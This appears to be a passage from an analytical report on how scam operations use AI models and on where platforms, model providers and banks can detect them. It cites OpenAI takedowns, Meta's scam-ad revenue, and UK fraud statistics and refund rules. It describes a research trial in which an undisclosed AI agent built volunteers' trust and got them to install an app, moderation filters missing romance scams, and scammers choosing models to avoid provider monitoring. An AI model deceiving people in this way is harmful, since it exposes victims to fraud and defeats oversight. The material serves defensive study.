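These conversations often move between services. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes an earlier case in which scammers in Cambodia replied to public social media posts by men who seemed to be over 40. They suggested switching to a more private messaging app, often within a few days. They then turned to romance, and later boasted about successful investments. By the time anyone mentioned money, the platform where scammer and target had met could no longer see the conversation. OpenAI could still follow much of it because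 the scammers kept using ChatGPT to translate messages, but it couldn't see whether anyone paid.

### Records of forced labor

The Poipet network also used ChatGPT to recruit and manage workers. It created advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, accommodation, meals and visas. The Record's *OpenAI* reports that the advertisements targeted people in India. Other users kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts.

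OpenAI couldn't determine what happened to any particular worker, but the records fit a common pattern in which criminal groups recruit people for ordinary jobs and then trap them with debts and threats. Deccan Chronicle's *Story of Kerala Man Trafficked to AI-Integrated Scam Centre in Myanmar* (2026) describes one such worker, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil. He had to pose as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and make each victim fall in love within four days. He said he chatted with more than 100 people at once while supervisors with electric batons walked among the desks.

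A social platform might notice the job advertisements, and a bank might notice the victims' payments, but neither would normally see a list of workers' debts. That list may be the most important evidence that only the model provider had. OpenAI's report doesn't say whether it helped anyone get out.

### What WhatsApp can see

WhatsApp encrypts personal messages end to end, so only the recipient's phone can decrypt them. The company's servers therefore can't check text, links and attachments the way an email provider's can. Tal Be'ery, a security researcher, told Computer Weekly that WhatsApp is at a disadvantage.

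WhatsApp has each account's phone number and internet address, which indicate a rough location. It can also see each group's name, description, picture and member numbers. It doesn't keep a log of everyone's contacts, but once it has identified a problem, it can see whom an account is messaging. It can also read messages that users report.

Message volume is another clue, and WhatsApp gives the example of an account that sends 1,000 messages a minute. According to his records, Koorimannil targeted about 50,000 people in a month, or roughly 1,700 a day, but he used dozens of profiles. With 30 profiles, he would have approached fewer than 60 new people a day from each, on average. A compound of human workers can therefore reach a huge number of people without any account looking much like an automated spammer.

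The BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says* reports that WhatsApp also caught accounts before scam centers had started using them. The company can't have relied on messages to find those accounts. Security Affairs' *WhatsApp cracks down on 6.8M scam accounts in global takedown* dates the 6.8 million bans to the first half of 2025.

A case in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) shows how differently the two companies see the same scam. Scammers texted Americans invitations to WhatsApp groups about investing. Anyone who joined found what looked like half a dozen people chatting, including an "investment expert" and several investors, some more confident than others. The scammers wrote every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block.

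WhatsApp could see the members of a group whose name resembled a real investment firm's. OpenAI could see that the conversation was scripted, though one of the texts also happened to reach an OpenAI investigator. After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them.

Meta is trying to check messages without weakening encryption. Meta (2026) describes Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp feature that it released to a limited number of users in August. The user's phone downloads a small model trained on scams that other users have reported. The model checks messages from people outside the user's contacts and shows a warning if one looks like a scam. WhatsApp doesn't learn about the warning or read the message unless the user reports it.

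This puts a check on the recipient's phone that doesn't depend on which model the scammer uses. But the user has to turn the feature on and believe the warning. It will probably help most at the ping, since a victim who has been chatting with someone for weeks may have saved their number. Meta publishes the detection model so that researchers can confirm it checks only for scams, but scammers can study it too.

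Meta receives anonymous totals of how many warnings appeared and how users responded. It can use these to detect false positives, but not to count the scams the model missed.

### Inside the compounds

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) examines how much of this work language models already do. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds and five victims between 2022 and 2025. The insiders were 115 low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 others, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

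In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and gained their trust, then handed them over to senior colleagues, who took the money. The paper's abstract presents the 87% as a share of scam labor in general, but the staffing data seem to come from this single division.

Starting in late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all 34 said their operations used ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in messages to translate or polish them, or had ChatGPT draft a reply from the chat history. This suggests that the practice is common, but it doesn't prove that every compound uses ChatGPT, because the researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts.

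The insiders also said their bosses strictly forbade Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. So some scammers already choose models partly based on who might monitor their use. Running a model locally would remove this worry, no matter who developed the model.

No insider described a scam that a model ran from beginning to end. The main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than using a model through an API. That could change as models get cheaper, but an interviewee in The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) said scammers would still need recruiters, coordinators and people to handle the money.

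### A week of texting with a model

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could win people's trust. They recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer spent seven days texting on WhatsApp with two partners, a person with six hours of training and an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o as a backup. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was an AI.

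Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

Of the 22 people who finished, 10 (46%) did what the AI asked and 4 (18%) did what the human asked. The volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). One described talking to the AI as "almost addictive".

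The trust scores are better evidence than the app installations. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some volunteers may have found the productivity app more useful. The numbers are also very small. If the human and the AI were equally persuasive, a gap this large would still arise by chance more than 5% of the time, unless all four people who followed the human's recommendation also followed the AI's.

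The human partners were also amateurs from a university, without the months of practice that real scammers have. The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas most people can ignore a message from a stranger. The trial suggests that a model could do much of the work of building trust, but these limits mean it doesn't show that a model would beat an experienced scammer.

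The trial used hosted models from 2024 and early 2025. Open-weight models are not far behind hosted ones, so a scammer could probably get similar results from a local model today.

### How content filters rated the conversations

Next, the researchers tested three tools that developers can use to screen messages: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance scam conversations, each spanning seven days, and had experts review 40% of them. For comparison, they also generated three other kinds of conversation, 250 of each. The table shows the share of conversations in which each tool flagged at least one message.

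| Conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The 18.8% figure overstates how well the tools detected romance scams. When Gressel and colleagues read the flagged messages, they found that the tools had flagged harmless remarks for the wrong reasons. OpenAI's tool, for example, had classified a friendly comment about someone's awkwardness as harassment. They therefore put the true detection rate for romance scams at 0%.

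OpenAI's and Google's tools look mainly for abusive language, so it isn't surprising that they missed fraud. Llama Guard did well on tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. But the romance conversations stopped before anyone asked for money and contained only affectionate messages that a real couple might send. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing emails pose the same problem.

The 0% catch rate is for tools that saw only the messages between the scammer and the victim. OpenAI's investigators could see that the Poipet accounts were also being used to forge legal notices and record workers' debts. Gressel and colleagues recommend analyzing whole conversations for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. A hosted model's provider could do this, and perhaps software on the victim's phone could too, but WhatsApp's servers could not.

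### If the network had used a local model

If the Poipet scammers had used a local model, WhatsApp could still have noticed them, banned them and reported them to the police, but OpenAI would have had no accounts to search. As with Dark Clark, the connections between the group's activities would have been much harder to find. Someone who reports a fake police officer on WhatsApp cannot know that the same group runs a gambling scam on Telegram and fines its workers.

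The number of people the bans protected is harder to estimate. OpenAI took steps to keep the scammers from returning, but it doesn't report what the scammers did next. In its experience, large scam centers very often try to start again after a disruption.

Platforms can also get leads without a model provider. Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026) reports that Singapore's police have been helping Meta's investigators identify whole networks of scammers. *Meta, Starlink and Microsoft team up with the FBI* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a joint operation that removed over 1.4 million accounts and led to 63 arrests.

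Starlink's part in that operation suggests that satellite internet providers could be another checkpoint. A provider can disconnect a scam compound without knowing anything about the AI models it uses. But this works best when hundreds of workers share a building, and Gressel and colleagues expect automation to let scammers spread out, which would make them harder to disconnect or raid.

People who receive the messages can also ask a chatbot whether they are scams. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to carry them out, though the estimate is uncertain because OpenAI can't count scammers it doesn't recognize. People could still get this help if every scammer used a local model.

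### The FBI's figure for AI-related losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Those losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion reported to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center that year.

The FBI classifies a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI. This doesn't establish whether the criminal used AI or, if so, whether the model was hosted or local. Victims who never suspected that a model wrote the messages won't mention AI, but someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" scheme might, even if people wrote all the messages.

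For romance scams, the AI-related losses were $19 million out of $929 million, or about 2%. This is probably far too low if ChatGPT is anywhere near as common in the compounds as Gressel's interviews suggest. This may be partly because the FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type, so a romance scam that ends in a fake investment may count as investment fraud. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of the $8.6 billion in investment fraud losses, or about 7%. The FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims don't realize how much AI may be involved.

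Even an accurate count of scams that used AI wouldn't measure how much risk AI adds, because many of those scams would have succeeded without it. The FBI's figure also can't show a trend yet, because the FBI didn't record this category in 2023 or 2024, according to its comparison tables for victims aged 60 and over.

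## Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms

Meta can read every advertisement it sells on Facebook and Instagram, unlike private WhatsApp messages, and can check the account behind it, whichever model wrote the text. Scam advertising should therefore be one of the easier kinds of misuse to catch downstream of the model.

Internal documents suggest that Meta's software flagged many of the scammers as suspicious and that Meta kept running their ads. Reuters reviewed material that Meta's finance, legal, safety and lobbying staff wrote over about four years. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the resulting articles, which appeared in November and December 2025.

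### What Meta estimated and what it removed

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 15 billion a day | Times users saw a "higher risk" scam ad, one with clear signs of fraud | Internal estimate, December 2024 |
| $7 billion a year | Revenue from those ads | Internal estimate, late 2024 |
| $16 billion, or 10.1% of 2024 revenue | Revenue from ads for scams and banned goods | Internal projection, late 2024 |
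| 134 million | Scam ads removed in 2025, up to early November | Meta's public reply |
| 58% | Fall in users' reports of scam ads over 18 months | Meta's public reply |

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents give a selective view that distorts the company's approach. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. Meta later arrived at a lower number, but Stone declined to give it. The $16 billion figure covers revenue from ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as scams.

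The number of removals can't be compared directly with the 15 billion to get a catch rate, because the 134 million counts each ad once, however often it appeared, while the 15 billion counts appearances. Meta's estimates work out at about $1.28 per thousand appearances.

The fall in reports is encouraging, but people may also stop reporting scams if they think it is pointless. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. In one later case, a hacker used a Canadian air force recruiter's account to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline, and by then a former colleague had lost C$40,000.

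Outsiders can also search Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its ads. When Japanese regulators did this in 2024, Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Stone said this wasn't misleading because the ads also disappeared from Meta's platforms. Deleting the ads protected some users, but the regulators' searches no longer gave them a fair sample of what remained.

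### How certain should a platform be?

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if this estimate is at least 95%. That threshold is not the share of scammers Meta catches.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 advertisers, of whom 400 are scammers. Its software gives 100 advertisers a 97% chance of being scammers, 200 an 80% chance and 200 a 55% chance. If these estimates are accurate, the three groups contain 97, 160 and 110 scammers. The other 33 scammers are among the 9,500 advertisers who look honest. (All these numbers are invented.)

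| Certainty required for a ban | Scammers banned | Scammers missed | Honest advertisers banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97 | 303 | 3 |
| 75% | 257 | 143 | 43 |
| 50% | 367 | 33 | 133 |

With a 95% threshold, the platform bans three honest advertisers and catches 24% of the scammers. If it lowers the threshold to 75%, it catches 64% of the scammers but bans 40 more honest advertisers. The software is equally good in every row, so the difference is due only to the threshold the platform chooses.

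The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let B be the cost of banning an honest advertiser, H the cost of leaving a scammer alone, and p the chance that an advertiser is a scammer. Banning is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which means when p is greater than

B/(B + H).

A 95% threshold for banning advertisers makes sense if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a scammer alone. This could easily be true for a platform, which loses a good customer when it bans an honest advertiser but still gets paid by a scammer it leaves alone. It is much harder to believe once we count the savings that victims lose. Reuters doesn't report how Meta arrived at 95%, so Meta may not have reasoned this way.

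A platform could also take steps short of a ban, such as asking everyone in the 80% group to prove their identity before their ads run. This would delay 40 honest businesses but not shut them out.

### What Meta did with its suspicions

In 2024 Meta began charging suspected scammers more for ads. Advertisers compete for space in an auction, and "penalty bids" make an advertiser pay more to win if Meta's software flags possible fraud, but with too little certainty for a ban. This should reduce the number of scam ads people see. But Meta earns more from each scam ad that still wins, which offsets some of the revenue it loses. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, so the policy probably did some good.

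Meta could be lenient even with advertisers it had caught. A small advertiser could keep running ads until Meta had flagged it for financial fraud at least eight times, and some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

Some scams didn't break Meta's rules. In late 2024, Singapore's police gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% violated its policies. The rest included offers of fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as big technology companies. Better detection software wouldn't have helped with these, because Meta's rules didn't ban them.

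In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers also could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta was earning an estimated $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk, so the team could have removed ads that brought in at most about 4% of that amount. The limit also covered revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

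Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from ads for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. But it worried that a sudden drop would upset its business projections. It expected fines of up to $1 billion, and according to one document, the revenue from the legally riskiest scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. The same document says Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this is company policy.

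### What happened when Meta tried harder

Meta's experience in China is the best evidence that it could have caught more scam ads. In 2024, Chinese companies spent over $18 billion on Facebook and Instagram ads aimed at foreigners. Meta calculated that about 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a special team, which cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024.

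Then, after what one document calls a "follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg), Meta asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. Meta also let new Chinese ad agencies onto its platforms again. By mid-2025 the banned share was back up to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its disbanding but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

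Some of the rebound might have happened even if the team had stayed, because scammers adapt, but some of it probably came from Meta's own choices. In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million in prohibited ads in the previous month. More than three quarters of this spending came from accounts that had special protection because they belonged to Meta's partner agencies. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the partners, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of the monthly total. Stone said that the numbers weren't final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

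The special protection delays removal. When Meta's software flags an ad from a top agency, the ad stays up until a person reviews it. That review can take days or may never happen. According to one document, the delay gives scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

Horwitz tested the system by buying ads that offered a 10% return every week. Agencies with access to protected accounts agreed to run them even though Horwitz said the ads broke Meta's rules. More than 20,000 people saw the ads. Meta's AI tool also suggested new pictures for the ads and the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Horwitz declined the suggestions.

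Meta supplied the AI tool and controlled the platform, so it had access to the information available to both a model provider and a downstream checkpoint. The ads still ran, although this was only one small test.

### Laws that change who pays

By the formula above, a platform would have reason to lower its threshold if leaving scammers alone cost it more. Suppose banning an honest advertiser costs it $19,000 and leaving a scammer alone costs it $1,000, which makes 95% the best threshold. If a law raised the cost of leaving a scammer alone to $19,000, the best threshold would fall to 50%.

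Meta seems to have taken this possibility seriously. One internal analysis calculated that rules making it liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion, more than the estimated $7 billion a year it earned from high-risk scam ads worldwide. Most of the laws governments have written are much narrower.

#### The European Union

The EU's Payment Services Regulation is not yet law. The member governments adopted it on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on December 1, and the full Parliament is due to vote on December 14 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of its rules will apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably no earlier than autumn 2028.

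The bank must refund a customer who was tricked by someone posing as that bank, unless it has good reason to suspect the customer of fraud or gross negligence. The customer has to notify the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the bank may then be able to recover the money from a platform that knew about the illegal content, or about facts that should have made the fraud obvious, and failed to remove the content quickly. The regulation doesn't require platforms to look for scams. According to Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026), negotiators discussed broader liability for platforms but dropped it.

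The Portugal Brief notes that the new refund right doesn't cover payments to a fake investment adviser. This is a large gap, because investment scams are common in advertising. A bank must still bear the loss if it had good reason to suspect a payment and failed to suspend it, and it could then try to recover that money from the platform too. But if the bank doesn't owe the victim anything, it has no loss to recover from the platform.

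Courts may also have to decide whether a platform "knew" about a fraud if, for example, its software gave the advertiser an 80% chance of being a scammer. If that counts as knowledge, the law would give Meta a strong reason to act on its suspicions, but it might also give platforms a reason to avoid forming suspicions in the first place. Nobody can measure the effect until the rules apply.

#### Australia and Singapore

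Australia's Scams Prevention Framework took effect on July 1, 2026. It covers banks, telcos and digital platforms (Gupta, 2026, *Banks, telcos and digital platforms are now legally accountable for scam prevention*). They must prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams (Libatique, 2026, *Scams Prevention Framework applications open for AFCA membership*). The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) will start hearing complaints under the framework in March 2027 (Martin, 2026, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*).

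A company that fails in its duties may have to compensate the victim, and if several companies are at fault, they may have to share the cost. But victims have no automatic right to a refund, whereas the UK requires banks to repay most people who are tricked into sending money. The complaints process hasn't started, so it is too early to know whether the framework makes platforms stricter.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, introduced in December 2024, doesn't make social platforms pay. It covers certain phishing scams in which someone steals a customer's login details. The bank pays if it failed in its duties, such as sending alerts about outgoing payments. If the bank met its duties but the telecom company didn't, the telecom company pays. If both did, the victim bears the loss. The framework also excludes scams in which victims make the payment themselves, so it gives Meta little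 reason to remove scam investment ads. Any effect on phishing losses would be hard to separate from the effects of Singapore's other measures against scams.

#### The United States

Governments, users and consumer groups in the US have sued Meta over scam ads. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, citing Reuters' reporting. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue over these allegations, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads* (Washenko, 2026). *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (MediaPost, 2026) describes a suit by three people who say they lost money to schemes advertised on Facebook and Instagram.

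A major obstacle to holding Meta liable is Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for content that other people supply. The Consumer Federation of America argues that the law doesn't give Meta "sweeping immunity", according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). Rhode Island alleges that Meta both profits from scam ads and helped create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The second allegation could matter a lot, because Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for content it helped create.

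The two sides also disagree about what Meta can do. MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026) reports that users told an appeals court that Meta has the capacity to keep scammers off Facebook. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports Meta's argument that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of protecting users from all misleading content. Both could be right, since Meta might be unable to stop every scam but able to stop many more than it does. If the plaintiffs win, Meta may have to pay damages or penalties, but it is too early to measure any effect on the number of scam ads.

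#### Checking advertisers' identities

Taiwan required Meta to verify the identity of every advertiser, and regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, making it cheaper to leave the market than to disobey.

Taiwan's government told Reuters that stricter regulation had reduced investment scam ads by 96% and identity impersonation by 94%. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. The government's figures cover two types of scam and reflect several measures, including its own AI system for scanning ads, while Meta tested verification alone. Neither set of figures measures how much money victims lost.

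Many scammers advertise in several countries at once, so when Meta blocked their ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often to people in other countries. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way. One internal analysis concluded that scammers would keep shifting to other countries unless Meta verified advertisers everywhere.

Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. It could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. Its policy staff planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, but Meta postponed the announcement and then canceled it. Stone said verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools. By the end of 2025, 70% of Meta's revenue came from advertisers it considered verified.

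## Payment fraud in the United Kingdom

A scam advertisement earns a scammer nothing until somebody pays, usually through a bank or card network that may be able to stop the payment. Two studies of spam from the early 2010s suggest that cutting off payments can hurt a fraudulent business more than blocking its messages.

### The banks behind spam

For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) collected three months of spam, visited the websites it advertised and placed over 100 orders, which revealed the bank that processed each card payment. A handful of banks processed payments for 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software that the spam advertised. Spammers could replace a blocked web address cheaply and quickly, but a new merchant account, which lets a business accept cards, could take days or weeks to arrange.

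*Priceless* (McCoy et al., 2012) examined what happened when such sellers lost their merchant accounts. Companies that owned the counterfeited brands made test purchases, identified the seller's bank and complained to the card networks, which pressed the bank to close the account. Persistent complaints hurt the sellers' business, especially for those selling counterfeit software. Some sellers adapted by finding new banks or by screening their customers to keep out test buyers.

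The spammers were easy to disrupt because they needed merchant accounts. A scammer who tricks someone into making a bank transfer needs only an ordinary account, which often belongs to a "money mule", a person who receives stolen money and passes it on. Mule accounts are much easier to replace than merchant accounts. UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, reported in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* that its members and the police disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025.

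### How a bank scores a payment

When a customer makes a payment, the bank's software compares it with the customer's past behavior and with known frauds, then gives it a risk score. The software can check whether the customer is using their usual phone, has paid this account before and is sending a normal amount, and whether the receiving account has links to known money mules. Some banks also analyze how a customer types and moves around the app, which may reveal a thief who has the right password. A card network sees payments from many banks, so it can notice if dozens of cards used at the same shop are later involved in fraud.

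A single clue is rarely enough. Suppose that one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and that three clues are more common among fraudulent payments than honest ones: a new payee (8 times as common), an unusually large amount (5 times), and a receiving account that many strangers have just started paying (50 times). If the clues are independent, the odds that a payment with all three is fraudulent are about

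(1/10,000) × 8 × 5 × 50 = 0.2,

or one fraudulent payment for every five honest ones. (These numbers are invented.) Real clues overlap, so banks train models on past payments and don't simply multiply. But even with three good clues, the bank in this example would be wrong five times out of six if it blocked the payment, so it might prefer to call the customer first.

These clues don't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the scammer's messages, but AI can still make the bank's job harder. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection software, write in UK Finance's report that criminals use deepfakes and invented identities to get past account-opening checks. If this makes mule accounts cheaper, more stolen money will go to new accounts with no suspicious history.

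### What UK banks stop and what they miss

UK banks publish unusually useful figures because they count fraud they stopped as well as fraud that succeeded. They divide fraud into two types. In unauthorized fraud, someone other than the account holder makes the payment, for example with stolen card details. In authorized push payment fraud, a scammer tricks the account holder into sending the money. The 2026 figures come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), which reports UK Finance's data for the first half of the year.

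| Period | Type of fraud | Lost | Cases | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Unauthorized | £703.4m | 3.81 million | £1.68bn |
| 2025 | Authorized | £576.4m | 248,070 | No figure |
| January–June 2026 | Unauthorized | £343.5m | 1.64 million | £810.5m |
| January–June 2026 | Authorized | £316m | 138,345 | No figure |

Banks prevented about 70% of unauthorized fraud by value in both periods. This is lower than the 99.9% that Google advertises for Gmail, but the figure is much better supported because banks have a fairly good count of the fraud they missed and email providers don't. People tend to notice when money disappears from their account, and they have a good reason to tell the bank, since banks fully refund the victim in more than 98% of unauthorized cases, according to Take Five's *Over £600 million stolen by fraudsters in first half of 2025*.

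Authorized fraud is rarer than unauthorized fraud but costs more per case, about £2,300 in 2025 compared with £180. Losses from authorized fraud rose 19% in 2025 and were 22% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Losses from unauthorized fraud fell in both periods.

### What "prevented" means

UK Finance counts fraud as prevented if a bank stopped it "without a loss occurring". If a bank recovers the money later, the fraud still counts as a loss. The banks compile their own totals, and UK Finance checks them for errors and implausible changes.

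UK Finance doesn't explain how banks value failed attempts. If a thief tries to spend £900 on a stolen card, then £500, then £200, and every attempt fails, a bank could record £1,600 of prevented fraud although the thief wanted at most £900. A bank might also count an honest payment that it wrongly refused, if the customer never complained. Both would make the 70% too high. But once a bank cancels a stolen card, the thief may not try again, and banks can't count the attempts this prevents, which would make the 70% too low.

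A change in the prevented total is also hard to interpret. UK Finance's Take Five campaign put the total at £870 million for the first half of 2025, so it fell by about 7% in a year. Banks may have got worse at stopping fraud, or thieves may have tried less often. Fewer attempts seems more likely, because losses and cases fell too. But UK Finance seems to have revised its data for early 2025. Its *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* put total losses at £629.3 million, while the 8% increase it now reports implies about £611 million.

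There is no figure for how much authorized fraud is prevented, probably because it would be very hard to produce. If a customer cancels a payment after seeing a warning, the bank often can't know whether the payee was a scammer.

One exception is a scheme that trains branch staff to recognize victims and call the police. In April 2025, for example, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work returned to their bank because the roofers wanted another £15,000. A member of staff called the police, who arrested the roofers waiting outside in a van. UK Finance says the scheme prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025. That year, customers lost £35.8 million through authorized payments made in branches and £301.8 million through those made by mobile banking, where no member of staff sees the customer make the payment.

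### Why authorized payments are harder to stop

If a thief uses a stolen password, the bank can look for signs that the person making the payment isn't its customer. But in authorized fraud, the real customer makes the payment on their own phone and passes every identity check.

Banks have had more success when the victim is trying to pay someone genuine. A scammer might pose as a homebuyer's lawyer and send new account details for the deposit. Since 2020 the largest banks have used a check called Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. If the customer enters the lawyer's name but the account belongs to someone else, the bank can warn them. By the time the reimbursement rule was introduced, the check covered most transfers.

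The name check can't help much if the victim intends to pay the scammer. Someone who believes in a fake investment company will enter the name the company gave them, which may match the name on the account. They may also ignore a warning because they trust the company.

UK Finance's figures fit this explanation. Losses from payments that victims meant for someone genuine, including payments to people impersonating the police or a bank, fell from about £220 million in 2020 to £139 million in 2025. Losses to dishonest sellers, fake investments, romance scams and advance fee scams rose from about £201 million to £437 million. (In an advance fee scam, the victim pays to release a larger sum that doesn't exist.) The name check probably contributed to the fall, but UK Finance also credits public warnings, and some criminals may have moved to more profitable scams.

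Losses fell in some categories where better AI writing should have helped scammers. Losses to "CEO fraud", in which a scammer poses as a company's boss and asks for an urgent payment, fell 53% in 2025 to £5.6 million. There were only 197 cases, so a few large ones could change the trend, but there is no sign here of an AI-driven surge.

A romance scam is much harder for a bank to recognize. The average victim made 9.7 payments of about £640 each in 2025, and a payment of that size is normal for many customers. The bank never sees the weeks of messages before the first payment, so a lead from a model provider would be especially useful. No provider can supply one if the scammer runs the model locally.

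### Holding a payment

Most UK bank transfers go through Faster Payments, a system that delivers money almost immediately, so scammers can move the money to a second mule account before the victim becomes suspicious. Since October 2024, the law has let a bank that suspects fraud hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days, which gives it time to contact the customer.

A phone call may stop some scam payments that an on-screen warning would not. Staff at payment companies told Frontier Economics for its *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) that specialist teams often have to talk to customers directly to get them to reconsider, which they called "breaking the spell". One company introduced payment holds together with new fraud models and clearer warnings, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. However, the company made the forecast itself, and it is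 impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to the holds.

Holds also delay legitimate payments. The regulator had estimated that delays and other inconvenience from its new policy would cost consumers £6–25 million a year. Frontier Economics did not measure this cost.

### Making banks pay for scams

Before October 2024, many large banks followed a voluntary code for refunding victims of authorized fraud. Banks that received the stolen money generally paid nothing. On October 7, 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator made refunds mandatory for eligible victims and split the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks.

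The victim's bank normally has to pay within five business days. It can deduct up to £100 and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. It can refuse customers who were too careless, unless a vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. It doesn't cover international payments, ordinary disputes with a seller, or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

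The rule gives receiving banks a much stronger reason to look for mules. Suppose that wrongly holding a £10,000 payment costs the receiving bank £50 in staff time and annoyed customers. Before the rule, letting a fraudulent payment through cost it almost nothing, so it had little financial reason to hold even a very suspicious one. Now it may have to pay £5,000. By the formula used above for scam advertisers, holding the payment is worthwhile once the chance of fraud exceeds

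50/(50 + 5,000),

or about 1%. The £50 is invented, but the change in incentives is real.

Victims have benefited. In the first 18 months, banks refunded 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). But only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims qualified. UK Finance, whose figures include international payments and larger businesses, reports that victims got back 65% of their losses in the first half of 2026.

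There is little evidence so far that expecting a refund has made people careless, as some feared. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, although some banks told Frontier Economics that this exception is hard to use. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of the rule, so most people can't have changed their behavior because of it.

Refunding a victim doesn't take the money back from the scammer, and victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims. The refund rule can therefore reduce crime only if it makes banks stop more payments.

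### Did the rule reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics, which the regulator commissioned, found that the rule probably reduced fraud losses. The firm collected data from payment companies that handle 95% of Faster Payments and compared April–December 2023 with the first year under the rule. After adjusting for the time of year, it found that losses were 21% lower, a reduction of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116.

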